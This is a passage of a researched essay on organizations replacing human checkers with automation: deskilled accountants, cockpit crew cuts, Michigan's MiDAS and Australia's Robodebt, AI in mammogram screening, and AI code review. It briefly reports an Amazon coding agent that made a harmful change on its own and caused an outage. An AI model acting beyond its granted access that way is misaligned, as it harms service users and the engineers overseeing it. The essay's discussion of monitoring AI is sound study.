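In 2015 managers replaced the software with a general accounting system that did not do this work. The one accountant whose job had been to keep up with the rules left soon afterward. Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking about figures that did not match. Nobody had recorded certain differences between the accounting and tax figures, because the old software had done it automatically and the accountants had not known it needed doing. The firm had to call in consultants from the software's maker.

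Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain this as a loop that reinforces itself.

1. The work is tedious and difficult, so accountants hand it to the software.
2. The software gets it right, so they stop following the calculations, keeping up with the rules and checking the results.
3. Without this practice, their skills decline.
4. The work would now be harder to do by hand, so they depend on the software even more.

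A second feedback loop involves the managers. The software improves the firm's results, so managers see no reason to insist on training, and the accountants become even less attentive. The firm had encouraged its accountants to attend outside courses but had neither required them to go nor tested their knowledge. Software errors might have interrupted either loop, but there were almost none. The Navy's training waivers continued for a similar reason, since each safe return made the previous waiver seem sensible.

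The firm had not cut the accountants' jobs. An organization can therefore become less able to check its automation without reducing its staff, and a headcount would not show the change.

The study covers only one firm, though, and the researchers relied on people's memories instead of tests of skill. Accountants who missed the software had some reason to stress how hard the work was without it. Two of them had joined at about the time it arrived and had never learned the hardest parts of the work, so skill loss explains only part of the firm's problem. The researchers also built the loops from the same interviews that the loops are meant to explain. Practicing accountants found the model useful, but that does not show that it is true.

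Studies of other office software have produced mixed results. In *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) cite one study that found no deskilling among users of business planning software, and another that found workers knew less about the task but more about the system. Knowing more about the system may make up for knowing less about the task while the system works, but it would not have helped these accountants after 2015.

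### How fast skills fade and whether practice restores them

The clearest evidence of how quickly skills fade comes from a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe. Researchers trained pilots until they were proficient, stopped them from flying for four months, and tested them again. The pilots could still read their instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, doing mental calculations, picturing where the aircraft was and recognizing abnormal situations. This is better evidence of decline than the 2014 study because the researchers knew how good the pilots had been. However, the pilots had stopped flying altogether, whereas people who work with automation usually still do part of the job.

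In a 1998 review of research on skill retention, Gan and Gan report that unused skills decay faster when a task depends on thinking or accuracy than when it is physical. The ability to diagnose problems and keep track of a situation can therefore fade within months, while well-learned physical skills last longer.

Skills do not decay at a single rate that an organization can plan around. The accounting case shows that skills can be gone after seven years, but not when they were lost. The colonoscopy study covers three months but may not have measured skill. People also differ in how well they first learned the skill. Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result about control skills may not hold if airlines teach new pilots less manual flying.

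Practice seems to restore skills, but the evidence is thin. The accountants studied old records and tax law, worked through example cases and attended compulsory courses. By mid-2017, about two years after they lost the software, their skills were clearly improving. They were qualified professionals with help from colleagues and outside consultants, so people with less support might take longer. None of these studies measured experts' unaided performance before automation, after automation and again after retraining.

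Practice also has to exercise the right skill. In the simulator study, pilots who said they sometimes practiced dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better than other pilots when instruments failed. The numbers are small, but Casner and colleagues suggest that airline training may cover only a few familiar failures. Rehearsing the same faults every year teaches pilots to recognize those faults but may not prepare them for others.

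An organization that schedules practice without AI may also have to check that people don't use it. In a trial run of their experiment, Shen and Tamkin found that 35 percent of the programmers told to work without AI used it anyway. After a stricter warning, about a quarter still did.

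## Staff reductions that did not make operations less safe

Airlines once flew most large jets with three people in the cockpit and now fly them with two. Fatal accidents became much rarer over the same decades. Some metros now run trains with no driver. These cases are the best evidence that an organization can cut staff who monitored its machines without becoming less safe.

### The flight engineer

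The third crew member was the flight engineer, who usually sat behind the pilots at a panel on the side wall. He operated and monitored the engines, fuel, electrical power, hydraulics and cabin pressure while the pilots flew. He could also watch for other aircraft and notice the pilots' mistakes.

Aircraft designers removed most of the routine work by simplifying and automating these systems. They replaced the wall of gauges with screens that alert the pilots when something goes wrong and, on some aircraft, list the steps for dealing with it.

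Pilots' unions resisted two-person crews. Boeing designed the 737 for two pilots, but according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*, United Airlines had to fly it with a crew of three until 1981. In August 1980 the FAA certified the DC-9-80, a new version of a jet already flown by two people, for a crew of two. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main US pilots' union, objected. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* (1981) reported that the government set up a task force after reaching a deal with the union that averted a walkout.

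### The 1981 task force

Most supporters of a third crew member argued that a third person added a margin of safety by taking work off the pilots at busy moments, watching for traffic and helping if a pilot fell ill. They did not call two-person jets unsafe. Manufacturers and airlines replied that automation had already reduced the work, and that a third person with little to do would get bored and distract the others.

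Jets with two-person cockpit crews had been flying in the United States since the mid-1960s. McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981), in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, compared accident rates on US passenger jets from 1971 to 1980.

| Accidents | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
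| All, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and it came mostly from turbulence injuries on Boeing 747s. Three-person crews did better in the last row, but rates per departure are a fairer comparison because most accidents happen near airports and jets with three-person crews flew longer routes.

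The task force concluded that the two records were statistically indistinguishable and that two-person crews were therefore "at least as safe". The second claim does not follow from the first. The published rates imply about 23 crew-related accidents for two-person crews and about 51 for three-person crews. With so few accidents, the true rate per departure for two-person crews could have been anywhere from about half the three-person rate to about 40 percent above it.

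Some of the evidence favored a third crew member. Two-person crews seem to have reported straying from their assigned altitude more often, although the reports were voluntary and the task force often had to guess the crew size. The task force also looked at near-collisions in which a three-person crew saw the other aircraft in time to avoid it. The third crew member saw it first in 37 percent of these cases, about as expected if all three were equally good lookouts. In those cases, the pilots might still have seen it a moment later.

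To address this danger, McLucas and colleagues urged the FAA to speed up its work on collision-avoidance systems, which warn pilots of nearby aircraft and can issue instructions to climb or descend. The FAA expected the first units to take three to four years to reach production, so the next jets with two-person crews would at first have neither a third crew member to watch for other aircraft nor the warning system.

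The task force unanimously found that safety did not justify adding a third person to the DC-9-80 cockpit. It reached the same conclusion about the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310, provided they passed certification.

### The accident record since

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958* (2026) groups jets into generations. The second, from 1964, includes aircraft with two- and three-person cockpit crews. Manufacturers designed the third, from 1980, and the fourth, from 1988, for two pilots. The second generation's ten-year average fatal accident rate was 1.11 per million flights when it last flew enough for Airbus to include it. By 2025, the rate was 0.14 for the third generation and 0.04 for the fourth.

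Second-generation jets were old by the end of the period their record covers, and Airbus has an interest in showing that new aircraft are safer. It credits much of the improvement to better displays, ground-proximity warnings and computerized flight controls, along with training and regulation. The figures do not separate the effect of crew size from these other changes, and flight engineers might have prevented some of the remaining accidents. But if removing them did any harm, the other changes far outweighed it.

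Airbus counts three fatal accidents in 35.2 million flights in 2025. It leaves out the Air India crash that killed 260 people that June, because investigators had not yet established the cause. The airline association IATA, which counts more broadly, recorded eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights, according to newmobility.news' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026). Even on that count, the rate was one fatal accident per 4.8 million flights.

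### Driverless metros

On a driverless metro, computers start, space and stop the trains. Staff in a control room watch many trains at once and speak to passengers over intercoms. Other staff move around the stations and trains to help passengers and free jammed doors, and they can drive a stranded train by hand. Many lines have platform doors, which replace one of the driver's most important jobs, watching for people on the track.

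Serious collisions are too rare on modern metros for accident counts to show clearly whether trains are safer with drivers. Individual accidents provide evidence for both sides. In Yokohama in 2019, a driverless train left a terminus in the wrong direction and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen passengers. A broken wire had stopped the command to change direction from reaching the motors. A driver would probably have noticed at once but would have had only about 25 meters to stop.

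In Washington in 2009, a train under automatic control hit a stopped train that a faulty track circuit had failed to detect, and nine people died. The operator on board the moving train braked too late. This fits Bainbridge's point that people can do little about failures that develop within seconds.

### Practice rules and control-room crews

Nuclear plants and airlines use regular practice, rather than relying on long experience, to keep the remaining staff competent. US federal regulations (eCFR) require a reactor operator to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter to keep an active license. That is 56 to 60 hours, or about 11 percent of a full-time job. Operators who fall short must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work before they return. At research reactors and others that do not generate power, the minimum is four hours a quarter.

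An operator could work all those hours without seeing anything go wrong. Gan and Gan report that each year operators must therefore also pass an operating test and practice specified abnormal events, in a simulator where necessary.

The airline rule they describe is narrower, requiring a pilot to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. It does not ensure that pilots practice navigating without the computer or diagnosing a failed instrument. Experienced pilots did both badly when researchers tested them.

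US rules also set a minimum control-room crew. A single operating reactor needs two operators and two senior operators on shift. The rules did not cover more than two reactors in one control room, so NuScale, which planned to run up to 12 small reactors from one room, had to request its own minimum. It first proposed six licensed operators and later three. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted three in 2021, after NuScale had tested crews in a simulator. NuScale's case depended on reactors designed to shut down and cool themselves without operator action. The case shows how a small crew can be justified in advance, but no such plant has operated yet, so the crew's safety is untested in practice.

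### Why these cuts worked

Metros have stayed safe with fewer staff largely because trains run on closed tracks and can usually brake and wait for help when they detect a fault. The Yokohama accident shows that this works only for faults the system can detect. These conditions don't explain why smaller cockpit crews did not make flying less safe, since aircraft meet storms and other traffic and cannot stop in the air.

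Removing the flight engineer from the 757 and 767 worked partly because automation took over most of the routine duties. ALPA had warned that the engineer's duties would pass to the pilots, and some did. When the US Navy cut its crews, however, much of the work still had to be done on board. Work can also pass safely to other people if they have time for it. Metros still need, and employ, staff to deal with passengers and jammed doors.

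Regulators also require manufacturers to show in advance that a proposed crew can handle the workload. For the DC-9-80, Douglas and FAA pilots flew typical airline routes with equipment failures, late changes of approach and a pilot pretending to be incapacitated. The tests had weaknesses, because the main method timed visible actions and ignored mental effort, and nobody compared two- and three-person crews in a full simulation. Still, Douglas and the FAA tested the smaller crew before airlines used it, whereas the Navy loosened its crew standards and measured the work across the fleet only years later.

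Rules requiring recent practice probably explain less. Pilots needed recent practice whether they flew in a crew of two or three, so the rules cannot account for why the third crew member could be removed safely. They do slow the loss of skill among the pilots who remain.

Airlines also kept two pilots, so each could still check the other. Flying with one removes that check.

### One pilot at the controls

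Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, so that long flights need fewer pilots. They call this extended minimum-crew operations. European rules already let one pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, and then allow 20 minutes to wake up fully. The manufacturers' proposal would leave one pilot flying alone for two hours or more. A more distant proposal is to have a single pilot for the whole flight.

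The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study from Dutch and German aerospace research centers. The resulting *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) drew on a survey of pilots, interviews with industry and two simulator experiments. One experiment, in an Airbus A320 simulator, looked at fatigue, boredom and sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking. The other, in an A350 simulator, covered normal flight and failures.

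The lone pilots found the workload manageable in normal flight but were bored, and 80 percent of crews in the A320 experiment reported high fatigue. Several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. When the sleeping pilot had to return early, crews found it hard to work as a team again. They handled an engine fire as well as other crews did, but the returning pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when it started. In the A350 experiment, a pilot dealing with a medical emergency chose the wrong airport to divert to. The crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot came back.

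Rutten and colleagues identified several problems that nobody had yet solved:

- **Incapacitation.** In an earlier simulation, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. No available instrument can detect as wide a range of signs.
- **Waking up.** Sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes. Pilots found it unrealistic to stay out of decisions for a fixed period in an emergency, especially if the one waking up was the captain.
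- **Loss of cabin pressure.** At 35,000 feet, a person has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. A sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand the situation and put on a mask in that time.
- **Toilet breaks.** The lone pilot has to stay strapped in. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between breaks on average, while the tests assumed that the other pilot would be away for two and a half.
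- **Cross-checking.** Aircraft systems could check some predictable tasks, but the researchers found no substitute for a second pilot's judgment.

They concluded that "an equivalent level of safety" with two-pilot flying "can currently not be demonstrated". They did not show that flying with one pilot is unsafe. The manufacturers had not shared details of their planned systems, so the researchers could not judge how well these would work, and at least one of the experiments had few participants. But a manufacturer that wants to remove a pilot has to show that doing so is safe, and none had. The researchers also expected no savings for airlines unless regulators let crews work longer hours.

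Pilots' groups welcomed the result. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, doubts that the new risks could ever be managed well enough. ALPA stresses that two pilots sitting side by side can spot each other's errors and take over at once. ALPA also opposed the two-person cockpit, which went on to do very well, so pilots' opposition alone is not strong evidence. The 1981 task force noticed that pilots tended to trust whichever crew size they were used to. This time, however, a study for the regulator also raises the pilots' main concerns.

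EASA had already moved its decision from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). After the study, it paused its work on allowing a single pilot. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that EASA first wants cockpits with systems that can manage workload, monitor the pilot's health, detect security threats and take over safely if needed. Airbus was expected to continue its research, according to AFM.aero's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025). In 2026, large airliners still need two pilots, and manufacturers have about four years under EASA's timetable to make a better case.

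## Expert review handed to software and AI

Flight engineers and train drivers both operated and watched machines, but the main job of benefits examiners, second radiologists and code reviewers is to check. An organization that replaces these reviewers with software removes the check itself, so errors can get through even if nobody loses a skill or falls asleep.

### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

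Examiners at Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used to decide whether people who were overpaid unemployment benefits had lied to get them. In October 2013, the agency gave most of these decisions to software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020) reports that the agency later acknowledged most cases between 2013 and 2015 had no human review.

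*Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, an opinion from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by people accused of fraud, describes the process.

1. The software compared claimants' records with what employers reported and flagged discrepancies.
2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire, with 10 days to answer online or 14 by post.
3. If the claimant did not answer, or chose certain multiple-choice options, it issued a finding of deliberate fraud.
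4. It demanded repayment and a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. The claimant had 30 days to appeal.
5. If the claimant neither appealed nor paid, the state took tax refunds and then part of the person's wages.

Fraud requires intent, which the software could not determine. A lawyer quoted by Bridge Magazine said that one form asked people why they had thought they were entitled to benefits, and that anyone who ticked "I needed the money" was found to have committed fraud.

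Some of the discrepancies were not real either, because the software could spread a person's earnings evenly over a whole quarter. Kevin Grifka, an electrician, earned $9,407 in early 2014 before his employer laid him off, and nothing for the rest of the quarter. Spread over 13 weeks, that is about $724 a week, so he appeared to be working while he claimed benefits. The state demanded nearly $13,000 from him. His lawyers argued that anyone who looked at his file could easily have seen the mistake. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* adds that the software often lacked information it needed because of a fault in importing data.

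The agency was relying on the accused to catch its errors. But it posted many notices, some about benefits paid years earlier, to online accounts that people had stopped using. In August 2012, the year before MiDAS started, the agency received more than a million phone calls and answered fewer than a tenth of them. Judges heard appeals, but FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the backlog of appeals, which had begun to grow before MiDAS, reached more than 26,000 cases in April 2015.

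### How often the findings were wrong

Several error rates for MiDAS are in circulation, and they measure different things.

| Who counted | Findings examined | Share overturned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State auditor, February 2016 | Those that claimants appealed | 92% |
| The agency, December 2016 | 22,427 made by computer | 93% |
| The agency, August 2017 | 40,195 made by computer, not appealed | 85% |
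| The agency, August 2017 | 22,589 referred to an investigator, not appealed | 44% |

The auditor's figure comes from Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). It probably overstates the error rate, because innocent people have more reason to appeal. The 93 percent figure comes from the agency's first review, though news reports sometimes credit it to the auditor. That review covered 22,427 of about 53,600 cases (Associated Press, 2017).

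The last two rows, from the State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), are the most informative. The error rate was about half as high when an investigator was involved. That may overstate how much investigators helped, since the agency may have referred clearer cases to them. Investigators still got 44 percent of their cases wrong. The court found that staff could make findings using the same decision rules as the software. Staff who did so would repeat any errors those rules caused.

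The state also reported that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud.

Nobody seems to have measured how often examiners were wrong before 2013, so the size of the increase in errors is unknown. Fraud cases rose from 10,535 in 2012 to 23,385 in 2014, according to figures in Bridge Magazine, although some of the increase came from searching older records. CSG, a consulting firm advising the agency on the project, had noticed that staff were reluctant to find fraud because they considered it too punitive, and recommended reversing this culture. Some of that reluctance may have been examiners doing their job of distinguishing mistakes from lies.

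CSG recommended that the software propose a decision and an examiner review it. The examiner would have needed a manager's approval only to disagree with the software. The agency did not adopt this design for most cases. The design would have been safer than no review, but it would also have encouraged automation bias by making it easier to agree than to disagree.

### Whether Michigan had too few examiners

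The agency had cut its staff the year before MiDAS started. Wyant (2012), in *Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency set to layoff 432 employees*, reported that it was laying off 255 permanent and 177 temporary workers, about a third of its workforce, which left about 800. Steve Gray, a law professor who ran a legal project for unemployed workers, told Michigan Public (2015) that MiDAS had replaced human adjudicators.

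Michigan said it laid off its examiners because federal funding for their jobs had fallen. CNNMoney's *Michigan to lay off 400 unemployment workers* (2012) reports that the funding fell along with unemployment claims as the economy recovered. About half of US states were losing federal funding in the same way. Michigan had signed the software contract in August 2011, so managers knew the new system was coming, but that does not show that it motivated the layoffs.

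The agency could probably have afforded to check the software's findings. Spending three hours on each of the 40,195 computer-only cases would have taken about 37 examiners, each working 150 hours a month, over the 22 months that MiDAS issued fraud findings on its own. At the roughly $81,000 a year the state expected to save for each job it cut, they would have cost about $5.5 million over that period. The state later agreed to pay $20 million in damages. A thorough investigation might take longer than three hours, but an agency of 800 people could have found several dozen reviewers if its managers had wanted the findings reviewed.

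Some staff noticed the problem. Gray told Bridge Magazine that people inside the agency had warned him in 2014 that the computer was making bad decisions and that they were making no progress with their superiors. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who had once run the agency, testified that he advised against the fraud rules and that his advice went "unheeded". The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan wrote in a later opinion in the same case that the director turned off the automated findings in August 2015, after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. Some of the remaining staff evidently had the skill and information to detect the failure but lacked the authority to stop it.

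Penalty and interest revenue may have made managers less inclined to listen. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that a state fund containing penalties and interest from people accused of fraud grew from about $3 million in 2011 to $155 million in 2016. The legislature took $10 million from it to help balance the budget.

### Ten years to put it right

The agency quickly returned fraud decisions to people. It told Michigan Public that from August 2015 trained staff investigated and decided every fraud case, and contacted the claimant or employer where necessary. The state later banned fraud findings based only on discrepancies identified by a computer. The agency could reverse the automation partly because it still employed people who could do the work.

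Compensating the people accused of fraud took years. Michigan's unemployment insurance agency finished reviewing old cases in August 2017, almost four years after its automated system, MiDAS, started, and began refunding $20.8 million. About 500 people had not received their refunds by February 2019, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019). In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people. By then some had lost homes or gone bankrupt, as Carr (2024) describes in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*.

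In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, the Sixth Circuit ruled in 2023 that two of the agency's supervisors were immune from a claim by four remaining plaintiffs. These plaintiffs had received notices and had several chances to appeal before the state took any money. That is a reasonable legal point, but a right to appeal protects people only if they learn in time that they need to use it.

Michigan is using AI to check food-aid cases. A state official told legislators in March 2026 that staff could review only a small number of cases by hand, while an AI tool could scan all of them before payment. Michigan Advance's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reports that staff remain responsible for every decision. Used this way, AI adds a check. But the state will have to pay part of the cost of benefits if its official error rate is too high, and that rate does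 not include applicants who were wrongly rejected. Staff who use the tool to lower the rate could get better at catching overpayments without getting better at finding wrongful rejections.

### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, later called Robodebt, to recover welfare payments. Software took a person's income from tax records, averaged it over fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. The averaging wrongly suggested that many people with varying incomes had been overpaid. The government treated the discrepancy as a debt unless the person explained it.

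Before Robodebt, staff investigated selected discrepancies, but the scheme shifted that work to the person accused. Information Age's *Crude and cruel* reports that a public inquiry heard the department tried to pursue about as many cases each week as it used to pursue in a year.

According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The government continued even though a tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging as proof of a debt and the government's own legal advice was that the practice was unlawful. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink's automated debt system* (2017) criticized the scheme's planning and testing more than two years before the scheme ended.

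More reviewers would have caught many of the individual errors, but ministers and senior officials did not stop the scheme even after the tribunal, the Ombudsman and government lawyers had found problems with it. As in Michigan, the government could immediately stop averaging incomes but could not quickly undo the harm. In June 2026 the court approved another $475 million in compensation. Services Australia expects payments for individually assessed claims to begin in mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme started (*New robodebt class action settlement*).

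### One radiologist instead of two

Breast screening is a much more encouraging case. In many European programs, two radiologists independently read every mammogram (breast X-ray) and confer if they disagree. Most scans show no cancer, so the work is repetitive.

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether AI could replace many of the second readings of mammograms. Researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women in a Swedish screening program to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI. In the AI group, the software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists in this group saw the AI's results while they worked.

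| Result | Two radiologists | AI with one or two radiologists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Cancers appearing between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Change in radiologists' readings | – | −44% |

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that the AI group had no significant increase in false alarms, and that most of the additional cancers found were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that in an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, the difference in cancers found was just short of statistical significance.

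Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which appear after a clear scan and before the next one. If one radiologist with AI missed dangerous cancers that two would have caught, the AI group should have had more interval cancers, but it had 12 percent fewer. The confidence interval runs from about 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more, so the trial does not show that AI reduced interval cancers, but a large increase is unlikely.

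MASAI is unusual in measuring the errors that the new process missed, whereas Michigan learned of its own system's errors only after it had taken people's wages. The change MASAI tested is also easy to reverse for now, because the radiologists who did the second readings still work in the program.

That may not last, because the radiologists in the trial had learned to read mammograms without this AI. The trial compared two ways of using these radiologists, so it cannot show how well someone trained with AI from the first day would read mammograms. The colonoscopy and programming studies give some reason for concern.

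Trainees would also have less to practice on. A program that does 44 percent fewer readings can give each of its radiologists 44 percent less practice, or employ 44 percent fewer radiologists to keep each one's practice constant. Double reading also lets a newcomer form an opinion and then find out what an experienced colleague saw. If the AI's marks are already on the screen, the newcomer may never form an independent opinion. Researchers could test whether this matters by training some new readers with AI and others without it, then comparing both groups on the same scans with the AI turned off.

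When a screening program updates its AI software, it also changes which women get a second reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version used in the MASAI trial with a newer one on Norwegian scans. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 percent with the older version. That is an improvement, but the trial did not test how the newer version would assign second readers.

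Hospitals could avoid some of these problems by keeping two radiologists on each scan and adding AI as a third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's results and the AI could refer additional scans for discussion. This worked better than conventional reading and let the radiologists keep reading unaided, but it saves them no reading time. Programs short of radiologists may not be able to keep two on each scan. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that several countries already find double reading difficult to sustain.

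### Product reviews and computer code

Companies have published much less about how well their automated reviews work. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, used to have staff assess new features for risks to privacy and safety before release. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025), based on internal documents, reported that the company planned to automate up to 90 percent of these assessments. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex issues. The documents suggested that the company was also considering automating reviews in sensitive areas such as risks to young people.

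Meta's plan depends on correctly identifying which cases are low-risk. A team that does not recognize a danger will leave it out of the questionnaire, and the feature may then never reach a human expert. In October 2025 the New York Times reported that Meta was laying off more than 100 people in its risk review organization. Each layoff makes the move to automation harder to reverse. Meta told staff that automation had made the results more accurate. Outsiders cannot judge this claim without knowing how many risks each process missed.

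AI-written computer code creates a similar problem. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an Amazon coding agent had contributed to a 13-hour interruption of one of the company's cloud services in December 2025, after engineers let it make changes on its own. Amazon blamed user error, saying that an engineer had broader access than intended and that the same thing could have happened with any tool. It also said that the interruption affected only one service in one region. Afterward it required a colleague's review for this kind of access.

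Amazon's explanation and the newspaper's can both be true. The agent made a harmful change, and the engineer's access settings let it do so without a second person's approval. The incident is evidence that a human check was missing, but not that layoffs had removed it.

Executives' statements about AI and jobs need similar care. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, collects several from 2025. Microsoft cut about 3 percent of its workforce and mainly cited restructuring. Amazon's chief executive predicted that AI would shrink the company's corporate workforce in coming years. Salesforce said that AI had reduced some of its hiring needs. Rohde accepts that these examples do not prove that AI replaced workers one for one. A company may also prefer to blame layoffs on AI rather than on weak sales or earlier overhiring. None of these examples shows how many of the people who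 left had been checking others' work.

Rohde argues that managers see plausible AI output, assume AI has replaced the skill behind it, and stop hiring and training the people who could judge it. His paper presents no new data, so this is a hypothesis. The Michigan case fits part of it, since the agency's director thought the system was working as intended while it was wrongly accusing thousands of people.

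### Review at the AI developers

AI developers have gone furthest in using AI to do their own work. Rohde reports that, according to Anthropic, AI wrote about 90 percent of the code in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. The figure does not measure how much of that code people read, how carefully they read it, or how many errors they caught.

Careful reading is hard to keep up. Mitchell and colleagues describe research in which experienced programmers supervising AI agents treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both assumptions save time and are usually right. But if the agent misunderstood the task, any tests it wrote may contain the same misunderstanding.

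Rohde reports that in a 2025 trial by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, experienced programmers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions while working on large projects they knew well. They also took 19 percent longer with AI, although they believed it had sped them up. Today's AI is far better, so neither figure describes current work. Programmers who reject most suggestions have to read them, but as rejections become rare, they may stop reading closely, as the accountants did with their software's tax reports. The programmers' mistake about their speed is also a reason not to rely on programmers' own impressions of how well they are supervising AI.

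Reviewers at these companies are probably among the most skilled anywhere, and they can use AI to help them check work. But they have to judge more work than they could produce themselves, in a field that changes every few months. Outside evaluators have found gaps in how developers monitor the AI agents they use internally.

### Fewer junior jobs

Because expert reviewers take years to train, hiring fewer juniors now means fewer reviewers later. The best evidence on junior hiring in AI-exposed work comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which followed millions of workers from month to month using records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. After generative AI began to spread in late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell 13 percent relative to the least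 exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and was less apparent where they use it to learn or improve their work.

At about that time, interest rates also rose, software companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic stopped doing so, and a change in US tax law made software development more expensive. The researchers partly accounted for these changes by comparing workers within the same firm, and they found similar results when they left out technology companies. That rules out a general slump at particular firms, but firms may still have responded to hard times by cutting junior programmers first, as they might have done without AI. The decline also began when few companies were using AI extensively, which is early for a large effect. ADP's customers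 are not a random sample of employers.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found that AI chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark through 2024. Denmark's labor market differs from America's, and an average over all workers can hide a drop in entry-level hiring. Still, the result makes it harder to attribute the whole American decline to AI.

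Even if AI caused the 13 percent drop, the drop would not by itself leave organizations without experts. They could make up the difference by keeping slightly more of the juniors they hire. That would not help a company that stops hiring juniors, or one whose juniors leave all the coding to AI.

### How reviewing AI differs from standing watch

Unlike the Navy's watchstanders, people who review benefit claims or code can usually go home, sleep and finish in the morning. So reviewers should suffer less from broken sleep, and an organization can often delay a decision until the right person is available.

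AI can increase the amount of work that the same expert reviewers have to check. If a team can properly review 100 changes a week and AI increases the number to 500, the team can either properly review only a fifth of them or spend a fifth as long on each. Adding reviewers helps only until AI increases the volume again. Many organizations will therefore use a second AI to do some of the checking.

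The second AI may make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10 percent of errors. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 percent of errors get past both. If the second misses 80 percent of the errors the first misses, 8 percent get past both, only slightly fewer than with one reviewer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrongly on one set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. People share errors too, as Michigan's examiners did when they applied the software's rules. But two sailors looking at the same tanker, one through binoculars and one on radar, at least have different information.

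AI may also be more accurate than the person checking it, in which case review can add more errors than it removes. Suppose an AI is wrong in 2 percent of cases, and a reviewer catches half of these errors but also overrules 5 percent of its correct answers. The reviewer removes errors in 1 percent of cases and adds them in 4.9 percent, so the error rate rises from 2 percent to 5.9 percent. To lower the error rate, the reviewer would have to overrule less than about 1 percent of the correct answers while still catching half of the errors. A reviewer who almost never disagrees with the AI may be exercising good judgment or may have stopped checking, and a manager who sees only the approval rate cannot tell which.

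## How much human checking ability to keep at each stage of replacement

An organization can test whether its reviewers still catch errors by giving them cases with known answers, without the AI, and counting what they miss. It can't learn this from their approval rate. Gan and Gan, an economist and a researcher at an AI safety organization, use such test scores to work out how much human skill an organization needs in case its automated checker fails.

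### Scoring reviewers without the AI

Suppose reviewers look at 100 software changes that contain an error and 100 that don't. Their hit rate is the share of bad changes they flag, and their false-alarm rate is the share of good changes they flag. Both matter, because someone who flags everything catches every error. The sensitivity index, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), combines the two:

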